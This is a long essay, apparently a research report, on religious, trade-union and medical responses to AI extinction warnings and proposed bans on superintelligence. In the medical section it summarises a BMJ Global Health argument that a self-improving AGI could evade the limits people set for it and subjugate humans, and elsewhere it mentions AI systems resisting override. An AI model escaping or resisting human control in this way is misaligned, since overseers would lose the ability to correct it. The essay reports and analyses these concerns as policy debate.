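The messengers acknowledged that AI could have "dangerous and dehumanizing outcomes" and that it would surpass human ability "in particular ways". They asked leaders in government and industry to develop, regulate and use it "with the utmost care and discernment". They did not say that AI might kill everyone or ask anyone to halt development. They wanted to approach AI with "eschatological hope rather than uncritical embrace or fearful rejection". Eschatology is the theology of the end of the world, so their hope was in how history ends.

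A former head of the commission explained in The Christian Post (2023) that resolutions do not bind individual Southern Baptists or Baptist entities, but are a serious indicator of the denomination's consensus. The messengers approved this resolution overwhelmingly. It is good evidence of what Southern Baptists could agree on in mid-2023, when the public debate about extinction was only weeks old, but weaker evidence of what they think in 2026.

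### Evangelical appeals to the US government

Evangelical leaders took up more of the language of AI safety in 2025. Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, who heads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, wrote to President Trump in the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), an open letter dated 21 May. The institute hosted the letter on its website, and its representatives shared it with journalists, according to Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* in *Time*. Other Christians could then add their names through a form. Those who did include Doug Clay, general superintendent of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination. The letter lists his title but does not present the denomination itself as a signatory.

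Moore and Rodriguez mentioned the end of the world only by citing Sam Altman. They wrote that he had suggested it was plausible that AI would cause it, and quoted his joke that there would be "lots of great companies" along the way. They also referred to "bold statements" by hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders, which must include the extinction statement, but they summarized these as warnings of "massive human suffering" and did not use the word "extinction". They may have thought the word would put off a president who wanted faster progress, or they may not have quite believed that AI could cause extinction.

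Their requests were mild. They suggested an advisory council that would include people of faith and consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They rejected any slowdown, telling Trump that they wanted to see the AI revolution "accelerating responsibly" and that America had to win the AI race. The only limit they set was on "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". These two demands are compatible only if a country can win the race by building useful tools without building such machines. The letter does not address which demand should take priority if winning turns out to require them.

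The next appeals were about present harms. The Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), a working group of faith leaders, wrote to the leaders of Congress on 23 June to oppose a federal moratorium on state regulation of AI. The National Association of Evangelicals joined this appeal in its own name, saying that governments had to protect citizens "from abuse and harm" and that AI was already beginning to shape schools, workplaces, hospitals and homes. On 24 November, faith leaders objected to a similar proposal in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group. In April 2026, others asked the congressional armed services committees to limit AI weapons, writing that, as a matter of conscience, a decision of this kind "must never be delegated to a machine" (Axios, 2026).

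The June appeal committed the National Association of Evangelicals to a position only on whether states may regulate AI. Its president, Walter Kim, went further in October, but as an individual. Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders signed the Pro-Human Declaration as an organisation, but it is built around leaders, and its signature does not commit their denominations.

### Interfaith texts and other religions

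On 23 October 2025, the day after the superintelligence statement launched, Kim and Moore signed a joint statement on AI ethics in Rome, where the American Security Foundation had gathered Christian and Jewish leaders to agree on it. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* lists Micah Goodman, Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition and Kristine Torjesen of BioLogos, a faith and science organisation, among the other signatories. The signatories wanted AI to preserve human dignity, prevent harm and remain under human control. Kim (2026) recalled the meeting in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, published in the *Wall Street Journal* the following July. Kim wrote that "we must shape AI before it shapes us" and described the statement as five principles, starting with accuracy.

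In Hiroshima in 2024, leaders from 11 religions, among them Buddhism, Hinduism, Islam and Judaism, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, as Benanti recounted in the Financial Times' *How the Catholic Church views AI*. The Rome Call is a set of general principles, such as transparency and inclusion, that the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched in 2020. Signing it shows a shared interest in AI ethics but is not evidence of a belief in extinction risk. Judaism, Islam and Buddhism also have no single worldwide authority that could commit all their followers as a pope can commit the Catholic Church, so even a prominent leader can sign only on behalf of a limited community.

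Individual religious bodies have published their own guidance on AI. The G20 Interfaith Forum (2026) compiled an inventory of religious work on AI up to February 2026. It includes guiding principles from the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, speeches by its apostle Gerrit Gong, ethical principles from the South American division of the Seventh-day Adventist Church, and the work of the Hindu leader Chinmay Pandya. The Adventist text concerns the ethical use of AI, on which a church can give members practical advice without taking a view on superintelligence.

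The main texts differ both in what they claim and in who stands behind them:

| Text | Who stands behind it | Danger to human survival | Halt or ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Baptist resolution, June 2023 | Delegates, by vote | No warning of extinction | None |
| *Antiqua et Nova*, January 2025 | Two Vatican departments, with the pope's approval | A danger that needs attention, less pressing than misuse | On the use of lethal autonomous weapons |
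| Letter to Trump, May 2025 | Individual Christian leaders | Cites Altman's remark about the end of the world | No slowdown, but no uncontrollable smarter-than-human machines |
| Fraternity appeal, September 2025 | An independent group that included the Vatican's AI adviser | No mention of extinction | On superintelligence, until it meets two conditions |
| *Magnifica Humanitas*, May 2026 | Pope Leo XIV | No mention of superintelligence; refers readers to *Antiqua et Nova* | Regulation of AI |

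### Why Moore, Kim and Benanti signed

The three best-known religious signatories of the superintelligence statement gave different but overlapping reasons. Moore told the Future of Life Institute that people should quickly build AI tools for medicine and other practical uses, but should not build "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". An almost identical sentence had appeared in the May letter to Trump as a caution attached to a plan for winning the AI race. By October, Moore was using it to argue for prohibition. Moore also called superintelligent machines "completely unnecessary". A ban is easier to accept for someone who thinks ordinary tools can deliver the benefits.

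Kim's comment, which Hardin also quotes, was more conditional. Kim objected to a race for superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters" and feared it could end up "undermining the incredible potential AI has to alleviate suffering". Kim's position would allow superintelligence under the right rules, which fits a prohibition that lapses when its conditions are met.

Benanti set out the fullest case in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, although the essay does not mention the signature. Benanti argued that AI must remain "a tool" and never become "a master", and that it is "morally unacceptable" to build systems that nobody can control, or to hand them too many critical decisions, whatever the outcome. From this Benanti derived the statement's two conditions, scientific consensus on safety and public consent. The essay is an opinion piece, although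 its title suggests the view of the whole Church, and neither *Antiqua et Nova* nor the encyclical contains the conditional ban that Benanti defends.

All three worried about losing control of AI, which is also where the argument that AI could cause human extinction begins. They did not take the argument as far as extinction because they thought losing control was already bad enough.

### From religious premises to a ban

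Religious writers on AI usually begin with the image of God. Genesis teaches that God made human beings in his image, and Christians infer that every person has a worth that does not depend on ability. The Southern Baptist messengers described this worth as "not rooted in what we do or contribute to society", and the Vatican explicitly extended it to unborn children and unconscious people. A machine that outperformed everyone would therefore have no higher standing than people, and its greater intelligence alone would not justify giving it authority over them. The premise doesn't by itself forbid building such a machine, because if nothing can take human dignity away, superintelligence can't either.

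The argument for a ban rests on human responsibility. In Catholic and Baptist teaching, only people are moral agents, and God has put the world in their care. They may use tools to carry out this duty, but they may not hand the duty to something that has no conscience. Building a system that nobody can control in effect does so, and people should therefore not build one until they know how to keep it under control. The argument depends on the factual premise that superintelligence might escape control, but not on a forecast of what it would do next, so even creating a superintelligence that ruled humanity kindly would be wrong.

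This argument is the strongest religious case for the 2025 statement, and it explains why the ban is conditional. If scientists could show that people would stay in charge, the objection would be much weaker. The argument also gives a religious reason to demand public consent, because a few companies that built an uncontrollable machine would be giving away a responsibility that belongs to everyone.

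The argument from pride would justify a wider ban, because if the ambition to create a mind greater than any human one is sinful in itself, proof that the machine is safe would not excuse it. In Genesis, people try to build a tower that reaches heaven and make a name for themselves, until God confuses their language and scatters them. Christians have long read this story of the Tower of Babel as a warning against the wish to rival God, and it is easy to apply to companies that hope to build such a mind. Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official who signed in 2025, offered a milder, secular version, in which superintelligence "without proper safeguards" could be the ultimate human hubris.

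The Vatican departments warned against idolatry, the worship of something people have made, and thought AI could be more seductive than older idols because it seems to speak. They condemned turning to AI as a substitute for God, which people can do with a fairly simple chatbot. A laboratory might also build a superintelligent machine that nobody worshipped. The risk of idolatry is therefore a good reason to change how people regard AI, but it does little to help lawmakers decide which systems to prohibit.

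Work is a more practical concern. In Catholic teaching, work is a way for people to grow, support a family and contribute to their community, so losing it means losing more than a wage. Moore and Rodriguez told Trump that virtually all religious traditions warn against a world "where work is no longer necessary". Superintelligence could take away much of human work even if it functioned exactly as its developers intended, so this argument against it doesn't depend on extinction. But less capable AI already replaces workers, so someone who cared only about work would have reasons to regulate AI long before superintelligence. A government could respond with job protection or limits on particular uses, and that person might never need the ban.

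The duty to protect the weak leads mostly to regulation as well. The Vatican departments feared that AI would widen inequality in medicine and benefit a few people while harming many, and they wrote that the treatment of the most vulnerable would be "the true measure of our humanity". Benanti argued that a narrow elite must not monopolise the benefits of AI, and mentioned the data workers and communities who bear its burdens. Fairer distribution would address most of these complaints. The duty supports a ban only when combined with the claim that a race to superintelligence would endanger poor people who had no say in it, along with those who chose to race and would profit.

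### Souls and providence

There are also religious arguments against fearing extinction. One is that a machine without a soul could never be truly intelligent and so could not overpower humanity. Benanti's essay comes close to this premise by treating wisdom and moral reasoning as qualities of the soul that no algorithm can have, but it does not conclude that humanity is safe. A reader commenting below the essay answers that even if people have souls and AI systems do not, nobody knows exactly what a soul enables its owner to do, so lacking one sets no limit on what a machine can achieve. *Antiqua et Nova* also denies that AI can think as people do, but its comparison with weapons still takes the danger to human survival seriously.

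The argument from providence, God's government of the world, is harder for a believer to dismiss. The Southern Baptist messengers confessed that God will bring the world to its end "in His own time and in His own way", and that no technology can usurp God's power. Balint-Feudvarski (2023), writing in the Croatian evangelical journal *Kairos*, discusses a statement on AI that similarly denies that AI will thwart God's purposes for the world. If God has already settled how history ends, an AI company cannot end it early by mistake, and warning that it might would seem to show a lack of faith.

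The messengers did not draw that conclusion, and the rest of their resolution suggests why they might hesitate to. They held people morally responsible for developing and using AI and asked governments to regulate it, which would make little sense if providence made human carelessness harmless. Another problem with the argument is that it would apply equally to nuclear war, a danger few churches dismiss. The Vatican departments assumed that God leaves people free to destroy themselves, and therefore asked people to take a stand against technologies that threaten human life.

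A believer may still be convinced that God will always preserve some part of humanity. That person could not sign a statement that AI might kill everyone, but would have no religious reason to expect the rest of humanity to be spared. In the story of Noah, God saves one family while nearly everyone drowns. This belief is compatible with Christiano's fear that most people could die, and with a ban intended to prevent it.

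## Trade unions

Trade unions have made strong demands about AI, but nearly all of them concern work. In 2023 the main British and American union federations, the TUC and the AFL-CIO, jointly described existential risks from AI as remote. The performers' union SAG-AFTRA supported a California bill on AI catastrophes in 2024. In 2026 it and the American Federation of Teachers signed the Pro-Human Declaration, which calls for a conditional ban on superintelligence. The AFL-CIO and the teachers' union passed their own AI resolutions that summer, but neither resolution mentioned extinction or superintelligence. Their objections to the AI companies are about jobs and who holds power, and unions can support a ban for those reasons without believing that AI might kill everyone.

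### The letter to Rishi Sunak

The British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said beforehand that people did not need to lose sleep over existential risks "right now", but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if the risks materialised, Computer Weekly reported. On 30 October, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners told Sunak in an open letter that the summit was a missed opportunity. The TUC, a federation of 48 British unions with 5.5 million members, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group.

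The signatories complained that the summit was "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of the most advanced AI systems, and that the corporations building those systems were trying to shape the rules. They said AI was already harming millions of people. An algorithm could dismiss a worker or mark down a loan applicant because of a postcode, and the police were using discredited software to predict crime.

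The union signatories included the AFL-CIO, the European Trade Union Confederation, the International Trade Union Confederation and UNI Global Union. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, adds UNI's European organisation, and the British Safety Council also names the teachers' union NASUWT. All of them signed as institutions, which makes the letter better evidence of what unions thought in 2023 than the two famous lists of that year, where nobody could sign for a union. (The British Safety Council also counts the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for AI, as a signatory. Cantwell-Corn, whose organisation helped to run the letter, lists only individuals associated with it.)

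The signatories objected to the order of priorities and the guest list more than to the possibility of extinction. The letter comes close to rejecting the extinction claim with the dismissive words "speculation" and "remote", and UNI Global Union repeated the passage on its own website. But "overly focused" implies that some attention would have been reasonable, and the signatories also wrote that dealing with present problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, was disappointed above all that unions had been "denied proper representation". The signatories' view of the facts may not have been far from that of Sunak, who had also said that the danger was not immediate.

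At least one American union leader, Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), did attend a Senate forum on AI that year. She said afterwards that the technology raised "serious concerns for democracy and humankind". She proposed combining innovation with "commonsense safeguards", and the union still wants roughly the same thing.

### AI in the Hollywood contracts

The Writers Guild of America went on strike in early May 2023, about four weeks before the extinction statement appeared. The contract that ended the strike in September prevents studios from treating AI-generated text as source material, which could have reduced writers' credit and pay. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require it and must disclose any AI-generated material it gives them. The two sides left open whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts, though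 the guild reserved the right to argue that this is prohibited.

SAG-AFTRA began a 118-day strike in July. Its members feared that studios would copy their faces and voices. Under the settlement described in the Los Angeles Times' *A 7% wage increase, new AI protections and other highlights* (2023), a studio must get a performer's informed consent to use a digital replica and must pay for its use. With limited exceptions, the studio must ask for consent when it wants to use the replica, not in advance as a condition of hiring. Background actors, who have the least bargaining power, received the same protection.

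The negotiators settled the hardest issue, the synthetic performer, on the last day. A synthetic performer is a figure that AI generates without copying any particular actor, so no individual can refuse consent. In 2023 the union won the right to be notified of such uses and to bargain over them. Three years later it won a stricter rule, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), under which producers may use an AI performer only if it brings "significant additional value" over a live actor or a digital capture of one. Union leaders expect this to keep such uses rare, though there is much room to dispute what counts as significant.

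Unsurprisingly, these contracts don't mention extinction. A collective agreement binds employers, and a film studio can promise not to reuse an actor's face but has no control over whether an AI company builds a superintelligent machine. The omission is therefore no evidence that writers and actors thought the danger unreal. To act on that danger, a union has to lobby for a law rather than bargain with employers.

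### SAG-AFTRA and California's SB 1047

In September 2024, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, in its own name, asking him to sign SB 1047. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) published the letter. The bill, which the state legislature had passed, would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to take precautions against disasters such as a severe cyberattack or a pandemic, and would have made them liable if they caused one without appropriate safeguards. One of its sponsors was Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement.

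SAG-AFTRA pointed to the bill's requirement that developers test for and guard against disasters, including attacks on critical infrastructure and the development of biological weapons. The union wrote that it "knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses", but its examples were pornographic deepfakes and stolen likenesses, which have little to do with biological weapons. The implied argument is that companies that had let their products harm actors could not be relied on to prevent something worse.

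The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* described SB 1047 as the first AI bill the union had backed that did not directly concern its industry. It reported that the union's list of legislation for 2024 included 18 other federal and state AI bills, most of them about replicas, deepfakes and copyright. More than 125 Hollywood figures then signed their own open letter, among them the union's president, Fran Drescher, its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, and 12 members of its national board. They wrote that the bill was "not about protecting artists" but "about protecting everyone", and that grave threats from AI were no longer science fiction.

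SAG-AFTRA's officers, at least, seem to have been really worried about catastrophe. The union may have backed SB 1047 to gain allies for its bills on digital replicas, since unions trade favours with other campaigners, and The Verge suspected that the groups supporting SB 1047 saw strategic value in joining the coalition. But Newsom signed two replica bills at the union's headquarters shortly before the Hollywood letter came out, which gave the union what it most wanted from him, and its leaders still kept pressing for SB 1047.

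People could support the bill without believing that AI might cause extinction. The comedian Adam Conover called much of the talk about a robot uprising "fluff and BS and marketing" in a video asking Newsom to sign, but said that the billionaires running the industry were causing real risks. Jason Winston George, a member of the union's board and negotiating team, compared Geoffrey Hinton to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb, but also said that he was "not afraid of AI" and only wanted guardrails on it.

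The Service Employees International Union, with nearly two million members, also backed SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed at the end of the month. Support for the bill is the closest that large American unions have come to the concern behind the extinction statement. But an AI-assisted pandemic could kill millions of people without threatening the survival of the species, and the unions, as institutions, endorsed precautions against that kind of mass harm without taking a position on extinction.

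### The AFL-CIO's programme

The AFL-CIO set out its own position on 15 October 2025, a week before the launch of the superintelligence statement. AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains eight principles, from stronger bargaining rights to civil rights and democracy. The federation wants employers to negotiate before they introduce AI, a human to review automated decisions about hiring, pay and dismissal, and developers to be liable for systems that harm workers or the public. These demands respond to complaints that employers can use AI to punish people for taking a bathroom break or not smiling enough, and to alert managers when somebody says the word "union".

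The federation's programme includes human control of AI, but only in the workplace. It says workers must be free to override an AI system's decision "in safety-sensitive or even life-or-death situations". A nurse, for example, would have the right to overrule a system's decision about a patient. The principles do not address a system that resists being overridden, which is the case that worries alignment researchers.

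In the press release for the launch, Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions and co-chair of an AFL-CIO task force on AI, said that "unregulated AI poses an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". She probably meant "existential" in the looser sense of a threat to a way of life rather than extinction, since she went on to talk about deregulation and about companies "building AI systems that harm workers without accountability". The AFL-CIO published the remark but did not include the claim in the principles.

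Local bodies can use more dramatic language. In a resolution passed in March on its own use of AI, MLK Labor (2026), a regional labour council in the Seattle area, accused the AI industry of seeking "to enslave the human soul". It took the phrase from an older statement of the labour movement's values. The accusation is moral and concerns what the industry does to living people.

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute was more careful when it signed the Pro-Human Declaration that month. In a supplemental statement at the foot of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, it supported "the spirit" of the principles, affirmed the five headings and added the AFL-CIO's eight principles. It did not affirm the ban on superintelligence by name. The institute also warned against accepting that AI adoption is inevitable, and argued that the technology has limitations and "does not supersede" the knowledge and experience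 that many jobs require. That view gives it little reason to expect superintelligence soon.

### With Bernie Sanders in April 2026

Several union presidents joined Senator Bernie Sanders at the Capitol in April 2026. Sanders wanted a moratorium on new data centres, where companies train and run AI, until the country had a plan for workers and communities. The speakers included Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers, Sara Nelson of the Association of Flight Attendants and the heads of both national teachers' unions.

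Shuler called the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous", as an alignment researcher might, but her reason was the lack of protection for people at work. Fain compared AI to NAFTA, the trade agreement that many Americans blame for the loss of factory jobs. He said that the "same greedy corporate power brokers" now wanted people to believe that killing millions of jobs would be a good thing (Shapero, *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*). In Fain's account, the danger comes from employers, who will do to office workers and drivers what they have already done to factory workers.

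Weingarten went beyond jobs and said that people had to make sure a human being was "in charge of society, not a robot, and not a chatbot". She also asked why unions should have to deal with AI "contract by contract" when it was a national issue. Nelson came closest to asking for a halt, saying "we're not going to take one step forward until regulation is in place". According to the AFT, the leaders' main message was that change is inevitable and that workers need a say in it.

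The unions' proposals fit that message. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* mentions that Fain has been pressing for a 32-hour week, and that Sean O'Brien, president of the Teamsters, wants the federal government to require a safety driver in every robotaxi. Both proposals assume that AI will work well enough to be worth bargaining over, and that people will survive to share the gains.

### The AFL-CIO convention of June 2026

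Delegates from the AFL-CIO's 65 unions met in Minneapolis in June 2026 to set the federation's official policy. They easily passed the main text on AI as part of a long resolution on good jobs submitted by the executive council.

The AFL-CIO's *Resolution 7* (2026) does not mention extinction, superintelligence or the loss of human control over AI. Its strongest sentence calls unregulated AI "a clear and present danger" to safety, privacy and democracy. The delegates accused "Big Tech billionaires" of releasing untested and potentially dangerous technologies, and demanded that working people decide "how and whether" companies develop and deploy AI. "Whether" would in principle cover a refusal to build superintelligence, but the delegates did not apply it to any particular system.

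They also said that the industry's "utopian visions" rest on technologies that are "often fundamentally flawed". This suggests one reason why the extinction warning has gained so little support among unions. The warning is based on the premise that AI companies may succeed in building what they promise, and many union leaders regard such promises as sales talk. AI systems have become much more capable since 2023, so it is now harder to argue that they don't work. The unions' case doesn't depend on that argument, because an employer can replace a worker with a cheap machine that does the job badly.

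North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention* also mentions AI in resolutions on health care, schools, international standards and the Department of Veterans Affairs, where the unions want AI and automation to stay "under human oversight". Another resolution honoured Pope Leo XIV for supporting workers' rights and called for partnerships between unions and faith communities. None of the summaries mentions a catastrophe.

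AFSCME, the public employees' union, took a similar position in August. *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), a resolution for its convention in Chicago, says officials are using AI as an excuse to cut services, eliminate jobs and outsource public work. It defines AI as a system that uses "objectives defined by humans". This common legal wording leaves out the possibility that a system might acquire its own objectives.

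Shuler later described unregulated AI as "the single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime", in a talk reported in the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*. Shuler gave the examples of medical staff whose AI protocols stopped them from treating patients, and an Amazon worker with back pain who died on the job after an algorithm denied a request for reassignment. Shuler said that unions were "anti-greed" rather than anti-technology. On Shuler's account, people have already died because managers trusted software over workers. As a remedy, Shuler recommended that the journalists in the audience form a union.

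### Data centres and the building trades

Electricians, pipefitters and other construction workers build AI data centres, and their unions regard the work as a source of well-paid jobs. Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO and the other co-chair of the task force on AI, was among the leaders at the convention who opposed the moratorium Sanders had promoted two months earlier. In Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*, Lynch said that "we can build data centers responsibly" and that hospitals and universities would need them.

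The delegates noted that data centres and the infrastructure around them already employ tens of thousands of union members. They demanded that companies build and run the centres in the United States with union labour, and that owners pay their fair share of taxes and of energy and water costs. The resolution also opposes "false solutions that throttle much-needed investment in the power sector".

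This interest clearly helps to explain why the AFL-CIO will not support a halt to construction. It explains the silence on extinction less well, since the signatories of the 2023 statement warned of extinction without calling for a halt to anything. The interest and the silence are still connected, because a federation that told its members AI might kill them all would struggle to explain why they should do the construction work. A text that must satisfy both flight attendants and electricians is also likely to avoid the question of extinction.

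The building trades can accept a ban on superintelligence more easily than a moratorium, because ordinary AI would still need data centres. The conflict would return if governments enforced the ban by limiting the computation in a training run, as the Future of Life Institute suggested in 2023 for its proposed pause. The largest and most lucrative projects might then be the first to be dropped.

### Why the teachers' union signed

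Weingarten has explained the decision to join the Pro-Human Declaration more fully than any other union leader. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute had talked with the union over several months, and Weingarten helped draft the text, though she could not attend the New Orleans meeting. She told Nguyen that the institute's outlook was remarkably similar to the union's "common sense guardrails" for AI in schools, and that the two had long been on "parallel tracks" without realising it.

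The other reason was political. The teachers' union had limited influence over lawmakers on child safety, but they would start to worry if other unions, religious organisations and some political opponents made the same demand. Unions recruit allies, as they recruit members, to gain influence, and they do not usually require agreement on everything first. Weingarten called the declaration a starting "statement of principles", and said that if the government would not act, "then the people have to force the government to do it".

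Weingarten's own writing from that spring supports this reading. In *The Race Around AI*, she wanted the technology to be "a boon to humanity, not a threat to its future" and warned of "a future where humans are no longer in control". Her arguments there concern children who stop thinking for themselves, robots in front of classrooms and a government that leaves everything to the companies, though the quoted phrases would also fit an essay on extinction. She also wrote that she was "not calling for a ban on AI", which was "here to stay", and defended the union's training academy for teachers, which Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic fund with $23 million.

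The AFT adopted a resolution on AI, *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on 18 July 2026, four months after signing the declaration. The union wants to ban companion chatbots for children until at least the age of 16, keep pupils from using AI in elementary schools, give workers the right to refuse unsafe or untested systems, and put a "tech tax" on AI profits. It opposes the unrestricted use of AI in warfare and cites Pope Leo among those worried about technology and the young. The resolution is long, but it does not mention superintelligence or repeat the declaration's demand to ban it.

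The union left the ban out of its resolution, which shows that the ban is a low priority. It does not mean that the union has withdrawn its support, because a resolution has to deal with what members care about. The union had accepted the ban as part of a coalition's package, but its own resolution covered schools, jobs and taxes.

### From job loss to a ban on superintelligence

The union argument begins with AI replacing workers. A company that had a superintelligent machine would need few people for office work, teaching or design, and the machine might soon help to build robots to do the remaining jobs. Even if the machine did exactly what its owners wanted and never turned against humanity, it could still leave most union members without a job. *SAG-AFTRA ‘On The Threat Of AI In The Workplace’* (2026) records that SAG-AFTRA presented this to other workers at the AFL-CIO convention as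 a shared danger, speaking of systems "that may one day replace or undercut you".

Replacement also threatens the unions themselves. A strike works because the employer cannot manage without the strikers. The actors' 118-day strike cost the studios a great deal because nobody else could do the acting. If a studio could generate a convincing cast, the next strike might cost it almost nothing. Unions can make up for job losses in one trade by organising another, but a machine that could do nearly all work would remove the leverage they have used to win everything else. This seems to be the best reason for unions to treat superintelligence differently from ordinary automation, although their leaders seldom state it.

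The teachers' union also fears that AI will concentrate "data, infrastructure, computing power and wealth" in a few corporations. Workers who can no longer strike could resist only with their votes, so unions care a great deal about who makes the rules. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, Weingarten and Nelson said "Hard no" to a federal bill that would have overridden state AI laws, and called it a giveaway to a handful of trillion-dollar companies.

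The declaration's ban fits this reasoning because it would last until there was both scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in", which would give workers a say in lifting it. A union can see the ban as a much broader version of its usual demand that employers negotiate before introducing new technology. Most members would also lose nothing under the ban, since it forbids technology that nobody yet uses at work.

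Raising extinction risk adds little to this case and might weaken it. Unions have no special authority on the subject, and raising it invites a dispute about probabilities that they do not need to win. It also presents workers and owners as fellow potential victims, whereas union campaigns depend on distinguishing between them. The signatories of the letter to Sunak already resented hearing about the danger from the companies that were creating it.

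If the AI companies guaranteed incomes, shared their profits and gave unions seats on their boards, they would meet most of the objections in the unions' resolutions, and some unions might well decide that the public had given its consent. These concessions would not make extinction any less likely, because the same laboratories would still be building the same systems.

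## Medical bodies

Three weeks before the extinction statement appeared, some doctors warned that AI might threaten human existence, but they did so as individuals. The World Medical Association and the American Medical Association (AMA) have adopted policies on AI in patient care, but neither appears to have taken a position on extinction. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) comes closer, because it fears that AI will make nuclear war more likely. In September 2026 a new group, Physicians for AI Safety, began asking doctors to sign a sentence modelled on the extinction statement, but with "severe harm" in place of "extinction".

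### The analysis in *BMJ Global Health*

*Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* appeared in *BMJ Global Health* on 9 May 2023. Two of its five authors held senior posts at International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), which won the 1985 Nobel Peace Prize for its work against nuclear weapons. Ruth Mitchell, a neurosurgeon, chaired the board, and Carlos Umaña was co-president. The others were Frederik Federspiel, Asha Asokan and David McCoy, who worked at a United Nations University institute for global health in Malaysia.

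The authors accepted that AI could improve health care and described some harms it had already done there. In a passage that Common Dreams reprinted, they wrote that an AI-driven pulse oximeter overestimated blood oxygen levels in patients with darker skin, who then received too little treatment.

The paper's main list covers three threats from the misuse of AI. The first is that governments and companies can use it to sort huge collections of personal data, which helps them manipulate voters and watch citizens. The paper cites elections in Kenya, the United States and France, and reports that at least 75 countries besides China were expanding AI surveillance. The second threat is cheap, mass-produced weapons that find and kill people without human supervision. The third is automation, which might eliminate tens to hundreds of millions of jobs within a decade. The paper treats job loss as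 a health problem because unemployment is associated with heavier drinking, depression and a higher risk of suicide.

Their separate argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI) does not require anyone to misuse the technology. A self-improving AGI could in theory get round the limits people set for it and develop its own purposes, according to a summary by Advisory Board (2023), a health care research firm. The authors wrote that people were trying to create machines far more intelligent and powerful than themselves, which might "harm or subjugate humans", deliberately or not. Connecting such a machine to the internet, vehicles, robots and weapons would give it the means to do so. They called this threat "potentially all-encompassing".

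The title refers to "human existence", so the paper is clearly concerned with survival. But the "existential threat to humanity" in its analysis is broader than extinction, because it includes subjugation, which people can survive.

In the passage Mogg quotes, the paper calls for "a moratorium on the development of self-improving artificial general intelligence" until effective regulation is in place. This open-ended condition makes the proposal more like the superintelligence statement of 2025 than the pause letter. BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, made the demand sound much broader in its press release, *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*. The release refers to a moratorium on "AI research", which would also stop work on software that reads X-rays. McCoy may have encouraged the broader reading by telling reporters it was "far from clear" that the benefits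 of AI in medicine outweighed the harms.

BMJ Group labelled the article "Analysis; Opinion" and noted that outside experts had reviewed it. Their review makes it more considered than an open letter, but it is still an argument and reports no new evidence about AI. It represents only its five authors' views. No medical association, including the federation that two of the authors helped to lead, appears to have adopted the analysis or the moratorium it proposes as policy.

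### IPPNW and the nuclear danger

IPPNW has member organisations in 56 countries, according to its *Vital Signs* (2025). A year after the analysis, it took a narrower position in its own name. Its *Submission to the UN Secretary-General on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) warned of "exponential risk to humankind" if states built AI into nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders learn of an attack and order a launch.

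The physicians feared that a machine would act on a false alarm. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a warning of an incoming American missile, judged it false and broke with the protocol for a counterattack. An automated system might have followed the protocol. AI can also speed up a war, which leaves leaders less time to question a warning as Petrov did. IPPNW therefore wants people to keep control of nuclear weapons and asks governments for a "permanent firewall" between the weapons and AI.

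The federation's leaders have also cited the wider argument about losing control, quoting Connor Leahy, who runs a company that works on controlling AI, on the danger of handing more and more to machines "until one day we're just not in control anymore". IPPNW's *Nuclear Weapons and AI* lists Leahy and Geoffrey Hinton as speakers alongside Mitchell at a webinar in January 2025. However, IPPNW has applied the argument only to nuclear weapons in its official texts.

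IPPNW (2025) published the Nagasaki Declaration in October after its world congress. The federation's international council adopted the text, so it has more authority than a leader's speech. The declaration names nuclear war and the climate crisis as "twin existential threats" and lists unregulated AI development among the things that make it harder to cooperate against them. It also calls nuclear weapons "the only weapons capable of eliminating humanity". The congress set up a working group on AI and the nuclear threat. The group's two demands, neither of which concerns AGI, are that the nuclear-armed states keep AI out of command systems and that nobody rely on nuclear power to meet AI's energy needs.

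Mitchell repeated the official position at the meeting of Nobel laureates at Castel Gandolfo in July 2026. In IPPNW's *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Mitchell said that AI "compounds and heightens" the danger of nuclear war, and that states had to eliminate nuclear weapons because they could not reverse AI's integration into weapons systems. In *Humanity…must summon the moral courage to prevail against the danger* (2026), a speech to the same meeting, IPPNW co-founder James Muller said that people must "abolish the weapons before, with help from AI, they abolish us".

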